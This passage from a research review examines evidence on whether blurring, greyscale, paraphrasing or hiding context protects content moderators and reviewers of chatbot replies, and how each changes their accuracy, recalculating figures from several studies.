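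The pleasant clips had nearly the same emotional effect as the cartoon without altering the evidence. This seems at odds with the earlier experiment, in which pictures of baby animals made experienced moderators more stressed. Crowd workers doing a single session may be easier to cheer up.

In a separate laboratory study, seven people tried every version. One said the crying babies were still frightening because the filters changed the image but not the sound. Another worried about frequently having to switch from greyscale back to the original when colour mattered. The clips showed no injuries, and many participants in the laboratory and three-day studies said that such crashes were too familiar to upset them much, so there was limited room for any filter to show a benefit.

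### Hate speech with the target masked or the insult softened

For text, Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, a tool that rewrites parts of hateful comments. They asked 80 people to delete or keep each of the same 100 Korean news comments, 50 of them hateful. Twenty saw the comments as written. Another 20 saw a grey box over the target of each comment, and 20 saw the offensive phrase in milder words. The last 20 started with both changes and could click on either to see the original.

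One comment reads, in translation, "As expected, Korea's downfall is once again caused by women." Masking hides the word "women", and the paraphrase turns "downfall" into "embarrassing moment". A participant said she wouldn't have considered the comment hate speech if the hidden target had been criminals. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and two of the researchers picked those that best kept the meaning. The researchers treated harmless comments the same way, so a grey box didn't reveal whether a comment was hateful.

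| Version | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms | Minutes for 100 comments | Severity of hateful comments (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 62% | 4% | 18.1 | 3.94 |
| Target masked | 75% | 54% | 4% | 18.1 | 3.56 |
| Insult paraphrased | 80% | 67% | 7% | 26.1 | 3.66 |
| Both, with originals on demand | 79% | 71% | 13% | 25.2 | 3.58 |

The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from accuracy and recall. Half of the comments were hateful, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless comments that people kept. For the original version, accuracy was 79% and recall was 62%, so people kept 96% of harmless comments, a false-alarm rate of 4%. Rounding could shift these rates by a point or two.

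None of the differences in accuracy or recall was significant, and Park and colleagues conclude that HateBuffer did not compromise accuracy. The data on masking are too imprecise to support that conclusion. Recall was 8 points lower with masking, with standard deviations of 28 points in the control group and 31 in the masked group. The standard error of the difference is √(28²/20 + 31²/20), or about 9.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 11. A 27-point loss would mean that masking makes reviewers miss more than two-fifths of the hateful comments they would otherwise catch. An experiment would need about 210 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point loss.

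Much of this spread has little to do with masking. In the control group, one person caught 5% of the hateful comments and another caught 98%. Participants had a definition of hate speech but not the detailed guidelines that platforms use, so they applied very different standards. If each person judged half of the comments masked and half as written, the researchers could compare each person's results on the two halves, and a much smaller study might settle the question.

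The interviews give good reason to think the loss from masking is real. Sometimes the target's name is itself the insult, as with "Democrap" for the Democratic Party, and a grey box over it leaves what looks like ordinary political criticism. When people in the masked and paraphrased groups looked back at their decisions, they wanted to delete some comments they had kept, often because of a slur the tool had hidden. Software that masks names to protect privacy could cause the same problem if it treats a derogatory nickname as a name.

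Paraphrasing seems to have had a different effect. Park and colleagues attribute the higher recall in the last two groups to careful reading and, where people could see the originals, to checking for slurs. The false-alarm rates suggest that these groups were also more willing to delete comments. People who could see the originals caught 9 percentage points more of the hateful comments than the control group, but also deleted about 9 points more of the harmless ones.

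On a live queue, the higher recall would not justify the extra wrong deletions. Among 1,000 comments of which 50 are hateful, the control group's rates would mean 31 correct deletions and 38 wrong ones, compared with about 35 correct and 124 wrong for the group with originals on demand. With 20 people per group, the difference may be partly chance, but it shows why higher recall alone doesn't prove that a tool improved judgment. One participant who saw only paraphrases said that in many cases she deleted comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario".

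All three altered versions made hateful comments seem 0.3 to 0.4 points milder on the five-point scale. Park and colleagues count this as a sign of protection, but it is an error for a reviewer who has to grade severity. Teams that check AI outputs often want to know how harmful a reply is as well as whether it breaks a rule, and a softened version could bias severity grades downward even if the yes-or-no decisions stayed the same.

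The comments may have seemed milder, but mood and fatigue did not differ significantly between the groups at the end of the session. On a mood scale from −24 to 24, scores fell during the task from 12.0 to 2.0 in the control group, from 10.7 to 2.7 in the masked group, from 10.4 to 0.2 in the paraphrased group, and from 10.4 to −0.3 in the group with originals on demand. Fatigue rose in every group.

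Time may be part of the explanation. People who saw paraphrases took about 44% longer than the control group, so they spent eight more minutes on the same unpleasant comments. They also had to work out what the writer had probably said. At that pace, a moderator who normally reviews 1,000 comments in a shift would review about 690, which an employer with a fixed quota might not accept. Even so, 75% of the people who saw paraphrases agreed that the softer wording had protected their wellbeing.

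HateBuffer's test was also easier than real use would be. The researchers started from a dataset in which people had already marked the target and the offensive phrase, and they checked the paraphrases by hand. A working system would need software to do the marking and checking, and any phrase the software missed would reach the reviewer unsoftened. A bad paraphrase might remove the violation altogether. An abusive chatbot reply is much like a hateful comment, but this risk matters more in a reply that gives dangerous instructions, where the violation may be a single quantity that a milder version leaves out.

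Park and colleagues also raise a problem with appeals. A user who appeals a deletion will argue about the words they wrote, but the moderator will have judged a paraphrase. An AI company disputing a reviewer's finding could likewise complain that the reviewer had not judged its model's actual words.

### Does blur protect the viewer?

Lewitzka and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, and the only one to measure intrusive memories. They recruited crowd workers in the United States, trained them on rules modelled on Facebook's, and showed them 32 pictures. Twenty-four were disturbing, including images of dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. The researchers measured mood and anxiety before and after the task. Participants then read dull science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came back to mind involuntarily.

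In the first study, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to see the pictures unaltered, in greyscale or blurred. The task made all three groups more anxious and lowered their mood, and the format made no significant difference. This is better evidence than most null results because the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For mood and anxiety, the data were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if the format had no effect than if it had one. Those ratios depend on the effect size the researchers assumed in advance, and the study could reliably detect only a small-to-medium effect or larger, so a slight benefit remains possible.

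The results for intrusive memories are less certain, but they suggest that blur may increase them. The blurred group reported about 42% more than the unaltered group, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% fewer to 112% more, so blur could make no difference or double the number.

In the second study, 365 people chose their own format. Those who chose an altered one fared no better on mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories, and they rated the memories as more distressing. Sensitive people may be more likely to choose an altered format, so the study can't show what effect blurring had. It does show that people's impressions are unreliable. About two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said it had made the pictures less powerful, much as most people who saw paraphrases thought the softer wording had protected them.

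Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that viewers imagine what is missing from a less detailed picture, which could explain why it would be just as upsetting. Someone who sees the blurred shape of a person on the ground may picture a corpse when the person is only asleep. In greyscale, a spilled drink could pass for blood. If the imagined scene feels real enough, it could provoke much the same reaction as the original. The effort of imagining it could also link the picture to more of the viewer's memories, so that more things would later remind them of it.

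Participants did report imagining what they couldn't see. On a four-point scale, people in the blurred group rated their effort to imagine details at 3.76, and people in the greyscale group rated their effort to imagine colours at 2.80. But the two groups answered differently worded questions, and Lewitzka and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't establish imagination as the cause. A more direct test, which the study didn't include, would tell one group to imagine what was missing and another not to.

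Older laboratory work offers a simpler explanation. Mastria, Codispoti and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective Affective Responses to Natural Scenes Require Understanding, Not Spatial Frequency Bands*, showed 15 people pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, filtered to keep only coarse shapes or only fine detail. After seeing each picture for less than a second, people rated their feelings and described what they had seen. In the most heavily degraded pictures, their feelings matched the type of scene only when they had identified it correctly. On this account, a blurred injury upsets viewers because they can tell that it is an injury, without having to imagine anything.

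If distress comes from recognizing the content, Lewitzka and colleagues' result was almost inevitable. In a pilot study, they changed the blur or replaced pictures until people could describe them despite the blur. This was reasonable, since moderators have to be able to do their job, but it may have preserved the cause of the distress. Distress could come from both recognition and imagination, but the remedies differ. A short neutral description of what the blur hides might help people who are distressed by what they imagine, but it would not help with recognition.

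Recognition probably doesn't fully explain people's reactions, because blur did weaken them in De Cesarei and Codispoti's *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement* (2010). Their ratings changed only slightly, though. On a nine-point scale, they rated their arousal at 6.23 for intact pictures of mutilated bodies, 6.15 with mild blur and 5.82 with stronger blur. They also blinked harder at a sudden noise while looking at unpleasant pictures, which is a sign of a defensive reaction, and blur did not change this.

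Shrinking the pictures lowered arousal ratings more than blurring them did. The rating for mutilated bodies fell to 4.93 when the pictures were shown at an eighth of their original width and height. None of the moderation experiments tested thumbnails. Thumbnails might be worth trying as a first view, although De Cesarei and Codispoti did not measure how well people could judge pictures that small.

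This work suggests that blur light enough for reviewers to judge the content may leave most of the distress, while blur heavy enough to remove the distress may also remove the evidence. Mastria and colleagues also found that people identified unpleasant scenes less accurately than pleasant or neutral ones, so blur may hide violations before it hides anything else. Their sample was tiny and their filters were not ordinary blur, but the strong fixed blur that Das and colleagues tested showed a similar trade-off, with one of the lowest exhaustion figures and by far the worst accuracy.

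### Why the largest study can't measure accuracy

Lewitzka and colleagues report a rough accuracy check. Out of 14 pictures that clearly broke the rules, people flagged an average of 13.56 in the unaltered group, 13.45 in the blurred group and 13.43 in the greyscale group. They take this as a sign that altering the pictures did not influence decisions, but call the analysis exploratory.

The result is too weak to support even that conclusion. The researchers had already excluded 15 people who missed more than three of the 14, so nobody left in the first study could score below 11. They had also chosen these pictures because more than 93% of pilot participants recognised the violation across the different formats. If blur makes some people miss violations, these choices removed many of the people and pictures that would have shown it.

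A larger exclusion affects the imagination explanation too. The researchers dropped 40 people who gave a wrong answer to any of eight harmless pictures, five of which were deliberately ambiguous, such as a soldier on a stretcher with no visible injury. The imagination explanation predicts that people will look at a blurred soldier, imagine a wound and report a violation, but the study excluded anyone who did this. Excluding them could also have hidden some harm from blur, if they were the people blur upset most.

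The three final groups were almost equal in size, at 103, 104 and 102, which is some evidence that the exclusions did not fall mainly on people who saw blurred pictures. But the paper doesn't say how many of the 40 excluded people came from each group. If most were in the blurred group, that would be evidence that viewers fill in what is missing and that doing so causes false alarms.

### Weighing the positive results

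Lewitzka and colleagues' first study deserves the most weight on whether fixed blur or greyscale protects people during a short session. Its groups were about three times the size of those in Das and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers measured people both before and after the session and registered their predictions in advance. Google's greyscale result came from working moderators but had no control group. Lee and colleagues found that negative emotions rose about as often with blur or greyscale as without.

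Lewitzka and colleagues' results do not contradict Das and colleagues' most favourable results, which involved hover and slider controls. Lewitzka and colleagues let people make at most one choice, which applied to all 32 pictures. They suggest that this may not create the sense of control that comes from adjusting each picture. They did not test cartoon rendering, and they measured reactions only within a single session, which took about 35 minutes in the first study. A tool that does not improve mood after 32 pictures might still help after 30,000, but testing this would require a much longer trial with professional moderators.

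### What people do when they can lift the redaction

Reveal on demand is the most promising design for accuracy, but nobody has shown how much it protects reviewers, because that depends on how much they uncover. Das and colleagues counted clicks and mouse movements but did not report how much of a picture workers uncovered or how long they looked at it. Their claim that interactive blurring reduces exposure is therefore based on the tool's design rather than a measurement.

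HateBuffer's interviews suggest that reviewers differ greatly in how much they rely on softened content. Of the ten interviewees who could view the originals on demand, five said they looked at them often, because they couldn't judge the softened version or felt responsible for getting the decision right. Another found it less stressful not to look, and uncovered an original phrase only twice. An average across the group would mix judgments of originals with judgments of paraphrases, and so describe neither kind of reviewer. A platform that adopted such a tool would need to know which kind of reviewer made each decision.

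When people can choose freely, most decline protection. In Lewitzka and colleagues' second study, 70% chose unaltered pictures, 16% greyscale and 14% blur. About half of those who chose unaltered pictures said they wanted to judge accurately. The participants were crowd workers with no job at stake. Professional moderators, whose employers may expect 98% accuracy, have a stronger reason to look at the original.

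Reveal on demand might help by giving people control or by letting them see less, and an experiment could separate the two effects. One group would hover over blurred pictures to clear the regions they chose, while software recorded which regions they cleared and for how long. A second group would watch replays of this, seeing the same content without controlling it. If the first group felt better than the second, the benefit would come from control, and if both felt equally better than people who saw the unaltered pictures, it would come from seeing less.

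*Image Safeguarding* (2024) proposes software that obscures only the unsafe regions of a picture and leaves the rest clear. A moderator reporting suspected child abuse, for example, may need to see enough of the picture to estimate the person's age. One of Lee and colleagues' participants similarly suggested turning only a stabbing into a cartoon and leaving the rest of the video alone. Obscuring only the unsafe parts would keep more context than blurring everything, but the reviewer would depend on software to decide what counts as unsafe. If the software covered a harmless object by mistake, the reviewer would have to guess what was underneath.

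## Labels given with and without the surrounding conversation

Researchers who build collections of abusive comments usually show annotators one comment at a time, without the messages before it. This puts the annotator in the same position as a reviewer who sees a chatbot's reply with the user's messages masked, although nobody intends it as redaction. Several teams have measured how much the missing messages affect the labels by asking people to label a comment alone, then asking the same people or others to label it with the preceding messages in view.

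*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how missing context can mislead a reviewer. A moderator who sees only "Keep the hell out" would probably call it toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people away from a discussion. The comment is harmless if the previous message asked for the title of a film with "hell out" in its name.

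### How many labels change

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, used comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Crowdworkers saw 10,000 comments alone and labeled 59 (0.6%) toxic. For another 10,000, they also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title, and labeled 151 (1.5%) toxic. Because the two sets contained different comments, the results don't show which labels context would have changed. But both sets were random samples, so they should contain similar numbers of toxic comments. Even if all 59 flags were right, workers without context would have caught only about 39% as many toxic comments as workers with context.

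Two separate groups also labeled the same 250 comments, one with the surrounding conversation and one without it. The group without context labeled 11 comments toxic, and the group with context labeled 16. Nine comments were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it, so the labels differed for 5.2% of the comments. Measured against the in-context labels, the group without context was 94.8% accurate, but it caught only seven of the 16 toxic comments, a recall of 44%. With so few toxic comments, the true recall could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. It is also uncertain whether context makes toxic labels more common, because a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time if context were equally likely to add or remove a toxic label.

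A much larger experiment found a difference in the opposite direction. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had the same pool of crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets twice, about three months apart. The crowdworkers labeled 10% of the tweets abusive when they could see the preceding tweets and 18% when they could not.

Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) reexamined these tweets in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* and found that context changed 1,070 labels, 81% of them from abusive to not abusive. (They report 1,070 as 12% of the tweets, but it is 13%.) So without context, people flagged about 75% of the tweets that were labelled abusive in context, but 59% of the tweets they flagged were labelled not abusive in context.

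Some of those labels would have changed anyway, because people don't label a tweet the same way every time. Nobody repeated the labelling under identical conditions to find out how many. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often. Only about 200 labels went from not abusive to abusive, so chance can explain roughly 400 of the 1,070 changes. That leaves about 670, or 8% of all the tweets.

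One of Anuchitanukul's team read all the tweets whose labels had changed and found a similar split. In 55%, the context was needed to judge the tweet. In 21%, the label given without context was a mistake, in 10% the context had misled people, and in 14% the tweet was unclear with or without it.

Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 online comments that ten raters each had already labelled without context, and had five new raters label each comment with the previous comment in view. They scored each comment by the share of raters who called it toxic. The score was lower with context for 24.3% of comments and higher for 9.6%. When they converted the scores to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of comments had the same label with and without context.

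The unequal panel sizes explain much of the apparent fall. Suppose context makes no difference, and every rater has the same small chance of calling a harmless comment toxic. Ten raters without context will produce a stray flag about twice as often as five with it, so the score will seem to fall with context about twice as often as it rises. The actual ratio of falls to rises was 2.5 to one. Xenos and colleagues report a similar trend in the yes-or-no labels, which stray flags affect less, so context probably did make comments seem milder on balance. They describe this as consistent with their 2020 paper, but that paper found more toxicity with context.

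### Why context raises some labels and lowers others

Annotators who saw tweets alone seem to have relied heavily on swear words. Menini and colleagues measured how closely the abusive label tracked profanity, using a coefficient that is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. It was 0.77 when annotators saw tweets alone and 0.39 when they also saw the context. One tweet read "I'm fucking hanging up now", which looks aggressive without the context, but the writer was joking with a friend about a phone call.

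Wikipedia's editors swear at each other less, and their hostility may be sarcastic. "Great argument!" looks like praise on its own, but in one of Pavlopoulos and colleagues' examples it follows a comment calling someone "inherently stupid". When almost no comments look toxic on their own, showing reviewers the conversation can lower few toxicity labels but could raise many.

How each team collected its data probably widened the gap. By the time Menini and colleagues retrieved their tweets, only 38% of those originally labelled abusive or hateful were still available, compared with 55% of the others. Users had deleted some, and Twitter had suspended some accounts. If the worst abuse had disappeared, the remaining tweets would include an unusually high share of friendly swearing, which looks less abusive in context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked workers who saw the previous comment whether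 it was more or less toxic than the one they were labelling. The question made them read the previous comment, but may also have made them look harder for hostility.

Menini and colleagues also report that people who saw the preceding thread called fewer tweets abusive when the thread was longer, from 12% after a single tweet to 6% after six or more. But people who saw no context also called fewer tweets from long threads abusive (14%, compared with 20% from short ones), so differences between long and short conversations explain part of this trend.

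Chatbots rarely swear at their users, so their replies are more like Wikipedia comments than tweets. Missing context will therefore probably hide violations more often than it creates false alarms. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of health conversations fits this pattern. When they gave an AI judge the user's history, the share of conversations it rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

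### Hate speech and the people who object to it

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, added a third label. Their annotators sorted 6,846 Reddit comments into hate, neutral and counter-hate, which means challenging or condemning someone else's hateful comment. One group of annotators saw the previous comment and a separate group did not. Each row below covers the comments that the first group gave one label, and shows how the second group labelled them.

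| Label in context | Called hate alone | Called counter-hate alone | Called neutral alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

Without context, people missed more than two-fifths of the hateful comments, and usually took them for neutral. One such comment was "A brick is more effective." The previous comment had said that a woman needed "a high-five in the face with a chair". (Yu and colleagues' own text reads the table the wrong way round and says that 34.2% of hateful comments become neutral when people see the context.)

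Without the surrounding conversation, annotators recognised even less of the counter-hate, only about a quarter, and labelled nearly a fifth of it as hate. One commenter wrote "You're a sick person" to object to a crude remark about incest, but on its own the reply looks like an insult.

If a platform had 1,000 comments in the same proportions as Yu and colleagues' data (28% hate, 23% counter-hate and 49% neutral), moderators who deleted every comment that looked hateful when read alone would delete about 252. In context, 161 of these would be hate, 48 neutral and 43 counter-hate, so about one deletion in six would remove a comment objecting to hate.

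Context would reverse about a fifth of the decisions, but someone watching only the deletion rate wouldn't notice, since 25% of comments seem hateful alone and 28% seem hateful in context.

Two other studies published enough detail for the same calculation. Recall and false alarms are calculated here as if the in-context label were correct.

| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
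| Number of items | 250 | 8,018 | 6,846 |
| Violations, judged alone | 4.4% | 18% | 25% |
| Violations, judged in context | 6.4% | 10% | 28% |
| Yes-or-no labels that changed | 5% | 13% | 21% |
| Recall without context | 44% | 75% | 57% |
| False-alarm rate without context | 2% | 12% | 13% |

These figures somewhat overstate the error caused by missing context, because they include random disagreement between the two rounds. The Reddit figures also come from an unusual sample. Yu and colleagues searched for hate words, and every pair contained one in the comment or the message before it. In an ordinary queue, far fewer comments would depend on context.

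### Whether agreement between raters gave a warning

These studies could show whether agreement drops when raters all lack the same evidence, but most report agreement in only one condition. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* that missing context is a source of disagreement that can be reduced, unlike differences of opinion. If so, agreement should rise when raters see more context, and low agreement would be a useful sign that context is missing.

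Three studies allow a direct comparison. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked crowdworkers whether replies in 40 conversations about films were relevant and useful. The crowdworkers saw none, some or all of the earlier conversation. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people choose the better of two chatbot replies to vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?". Some people also saw invented details about the user, such as whether the user had high blood pressure.

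| Judgment | Measure | Agreement without context | Agreement with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | Alpha | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Relevance (Siro and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Usefulness (Siro and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Better reply (Malaviya and colleagues) | Share of votes matching the majority | 66–71% | 71–75% |

Agreement gave no warning on toxicity. It was as high without context as with it, even though people without context flagged far fewer comments.

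Agreement between raters was misleading for usefulness. Raters agreed more when they saw none of the earlier conversation, but only about 15% of replies received the same label as they did when raters saw all of it. Siro and colleagues attribute the lower agreement with full context to conflicting evidence. For example, a user might express interest in a film they had discussed earlier, and only raters who had read the whole conversation would have to decide whether recommending it again was useful.

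Reviewers agreed more on relevance when they had context. Their agreement on which reply was better also rose, by 3 to 5 points, but that increase was not statistically significant. Even where agreement rose, a manager would need the figures with and without context to notice the problem, because a kappa of 0.53 alone could mean that evidence is missing or just that the task is hard.

The other studies can't show whether anyone could have detected the problem from agreement scores. Menini and colleagues and Xenos and colleagues report agreement only for labels given with context. Both use a version of kappa that assumes people would agree half the time by chance, which inflates the score when about nine in ten items get the same label. Yu and colleagues discarded the least reliable annotators until alpha reached 0.6, which guaranteed respectable agreement. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak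 (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context*, report positive effects of labelling hate speech in context, but they too judge the labels by how well annotators agree.

### Whether context itself misleads people

Labels given in context are also judgments and can be wrong, though the discussion so far treats them as correct. An angry thread might make a mild reply seem hostile, or a reader might side with one of the people arguing. Yu and colleagues showed annotators only the previous comment as context, partly because earlier research had found that a full conversation can affect an annotator's own stance. Anuchitanukul and colleagues thought context had misled people in 10% of the cases where the label changed. In one case, a tweet calling a politician "a disgusting excuse for a human" was labeled abusive when people saw it alone, but not abusive after they read other criticism of him.

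By the same count, annotators needed the context more than five times as often as it misled them. But the person counting had also read the context and could have been misled in the same way.

A better check compares labels with a standard that does not come from another reader. For *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 people talking about subjects such as an embarrassing moment and asked them to rate their own feelings. Crowdworkers then rated short clips, either in their original order or shuffled among clips of other speakers. Ratings of clips in order were closer to the speakers' own. For how positive the speaker felt, the average gap was 1.20 points with shuffled clips and 1.14 with ordered clips in recordings made during exams, and 1.20 and 1.12 in those made afterwards. But raters agreed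 with each other more when the clips were shuffled.

This is evidence that context can make judgments more accurate while making raters agree less. But the accuracy gains were small, and the design may have favoured context. Speakers gave one rating for a whole answer, and only raters who heard the clips in order could form a similar overall impression.

The previous message may bias reviewers, but for many rules this objection matters less because reviewers can't apply the rule without that message. For example, if a policy forbids encouraging violence, a reply that recommends a brick breaks the policy only because of the message it answers.

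### Judgments of chatbot conversations

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) collected people's safety judgments of 450 questions that a user might put to a chatbot, each paired with one context that made it safe and one that made it unsafe. Twenty-one people judged each pairing, and here too context had a large and statistically significant influence. But the researchers assigned the contexts as formal descriptions, and people judged the questions rather than a chatbot's answers.

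Context mattered more for some of the 45 categories of question than for others. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which reuses the data, left out four of them. People had judged every question about crimes against children unsafe whatever the context, and context had made no significant difference for questions about evading law enforcement, non-sexual explicit content or promoting social stereotypes. A reviewer could probably judge requests in these four categories without the surrounding conversation.

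Malaviya and colleagues tested how context affects judgments of chatbot replies, using three pairs of models. When human judges read the same replies with and without details about the user, they preferred the same model in all three comparisons, although ties became much more common in two of them. When AI judges did so, the preferred model changed in all three. The human preference did switch in two comparisons when the chatbots also received the details and wrote new replies, but then the judges were reading different material. Even where the overall result stayed the same, many verdicts on individual replies could have changed, as they did with the Reddit comments.

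Estimating human errors from AI judges is risky. In Malaviya and colleagues' data, the AI judges reacted more strongly to context than people did. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges on safety and found that they rarely changed a verdict when the context contradicted their prior assumptions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's figures could therefore be too high or too low for human reviewers.

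Siro and colleagues came closest to testing people on replies with the user's real earlier messages, but a person had written the "system" replies, and nobody judged their safety. Raters judged replies more favourably when they saw less of the conversation, apparently because they had no grounds for marking a reply down. Safety reviewers who were similarly lenient would miss violations. Researchers could test whether this happens by comparing the share of violations reviewers catch in the same logged replies with and without the user's earlier messages.

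### Showing part of the conversation

Reviewers may not need the whole conversation. Siro and colleagues also showed raters replies with only one piece of context, either the user's first request for a film or a summary by GPT-4. They found the request with a simple search for phrases such as "looking for". With the request, kappa was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with the full conversation. With the summary, kappa was 0.60 for relevance and 0.63 for usefulness, and raters complained that the summaries did not convey the user's emotions.

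The researchers conclude that the first request can largely replace the full conversation, giving raters less to read. But they had no ratings from the users, and they acknowledge that raters who agreed on a label may not have chosen the most accurate one. These users also tended to want the same kind of film throughout. The first request may be less adequate when important details come later, as when someone asks for an exercise plan in their first message and mentions a heart condition in their eighth.

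Software could instead select the items that need context. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much its toxicity score would change if raters saw the previous message. Given one comment that was context-sensitive and one that wasn't, the model ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. A platform could use such a model to keep most conversations masked and reveal the previous message only where it is likely to matter. But the test counted a comment as context-sensitive only if it looked more toxic alone than in context. It therefore measures how well the model finds likely false alarms, and gives little evidence of how well it finds harmless-looking comments that context would show to be toxic.

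Topic would not be a reliable guide either. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the AI judge rated fitness conversations among the safest when it was given only the conversation, but among the riskiest when it was also given the user's medical conditions.

Reviewers could also say when they lack the evidence to decide. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, gave annotators of audio clips a "Cannot say" option for recordings that were unclear, cut short or dependent on context. In redacted review, that answer could trigger escalation. But the people who called "A brick is more effective" neutral might not have used such an option, because the comment doesn't look incomplete.

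## Tests that hid identity or background from human judges

Raters who couldn't see the earlier messages in a conversation lacked information they needed. But redaction also removes details that wouldn't have helped, some of which might have misled the reviewer. A suspect's race, for example, doesn't tell a prosecutor whether the evidence supports a charge, but it may still affect the decision. Information is diagnostic if it helps to decide the case under the rule the judge must apply, and biasing if it sways the judge without bearing on the case. Hiding biasing information can make judgments more accurate, even though hiding diagnostic information makes them less accurate.

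### Video that hides who someone is

Behavioural researchers often pay people to watch recordings and note each time someone nods or smiles, which doesn't require knowing who that person is. *Glance Privacy* (Gordon, Lasecki and colleagues, 2014) tested whether blurring the video could hide the person's identity but leave the behaviour visible. Crowdworkers watched 30-second clips of two people on a date, either clear or blurred, and noted when one of them nodded. Then, without warning, the workers saw photographs of six similar-looking people, one of whom had been in the video.

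Among workers who had seen the clear video, 29 of 43 (67%) identified the right person. Among those who had seen the blurred video, 6 of 35 (17%) did, about the rate expected from picking a photograph at random. Blur barely changed precision, the share of reported nods that were real, which was 94.2% for clear video and 93.9% for blurred video.

Gordon and colleagues conclude that workers coded both versions accurately, but they give recall as 0.016 and 0.017 without explaining them. Taken literally, these figures mean that workers missed more than 98% of the nods in both versions. The figures may be misprinted or reflect an unusual way of counting. Without a usable recall figure, the pilot shows only that blur didn't make workers report nods that never happened.

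Lasecki's team published a fuller study, *Exploring Privacy and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Crowdsourced Behavioral Video Coding*, in 2015. According to a summary by Sukrit V (2017), workers' ability to identify people fell more steeply than their coding accuracy as the blur grew stronger. Workers who knew in advance that they would face a line-up did no better. That is reassuring about curious reviewers, but a stranger's face is fairly easy to hide. A neighbour might recognise someone's voice, clothes or living room, a possibility that Gordon and colleagues left for later work.

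The 2015 study also left a clear window over the mouth when workers had to code smiles. Reviewers of AI-generated video could likewise get a clear view of only the part that the rule concerns, if someone knows beforehand which part that is. Kumavat (2016), in *Video annotation by crowd workers with privacy-preserving local disclosure*, removes this requirement by starting with a heavy blur and letting workers test guesses about what it hides, while keeping faces concealed.

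### When the face is part of the evidence

Hiding a face should reduce accuracy more when the judgment depends on eye contact and expression. *Crowdsourced privacy-preserved feature tagging of short home videos* (Washington, Tariq and colleagues, 2021) used 50 home videos of children, half of whom had an autism diagnosis. Crowdworkers answered questions about each child's behaviour, and a statistical model used the answers to classify the child as autistic or not. With a red box over the child's face and the voice shifted to a lower pitch, the model correctly classified 24 of the 25 autistic children and 20 of the 25 others.

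On unaltered versions of the same videos, the system scored at least 95% on every measure with the best way of combining workers' answers. It therefore wrongly flagged at most one of the 25 children without autism, compared with five when the face and voice were disguised. The abstract nevertheless describes the 88% accuracy on the disguised videos as comparable to that of earlier methods that used unaltered video.

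A second study, *Crowd annotations can approximate clinical autism impressions from short home videos* (Washington, Chrisman and colleagues, 2022), had a better design. It had 40 workers rate 60 videos in four versions. Each worker saw only one version of each video, and different workers saw the others, so every version covered the same children. One version, called optical flow, replaced the picture with colours showing the direction and speed of movement.

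| Version | Autistic children identified, of 30 | Other children identified, of 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26 | 28 | 90.0% |
| Pixelated | 24 | 27 | 85.0% |
| Optical flow | 27 | 24 | 85.0% |
| Blurred | 25 | 25 | 83.3% |

The filters seem to have lowered accuracy by a few points, but results for the unaltered and blurred versions differ by only four videos. Even if blur had changed just four verdicts, all for the worse, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. Elsewhere, the paper gives the result for workers as 25 autistic and 27 other children, two fewer than in the table's first row.

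A smaller side test suggests that workers didn't rely much on the picture. Accuracy was 93% with both the lightest blur and the heaviest, which used a blurring window as large as the whole frame. The filters altered only the image, and several questions concerned speech, so workers could probably answer many of them by listening. The result is encouraging for diagnosing autism from disguised video, but it is weak evidence of how well people judge blurred behaviour by sight. The workers were also the best 40 of 1,000 candidates.

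### Police reports with race masked

In law, redaction is meant to improve decisions. For *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) built software that masked race, names, locations, and hair and eye colour in police reports for a large American district attorney's office. It replaced names with labels such as "[Victim 1]" so that prosecutors could follow who did what. It left people's sex visible because that information might help a prosecutor judge whether both sides had provoked a fight.

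Prosecutors first recorded a preliminary decision on each case, based on the masked report and some basic facts, such as the proposed charges. A day or two later they read the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. If they changed their minds, they had to explain why.

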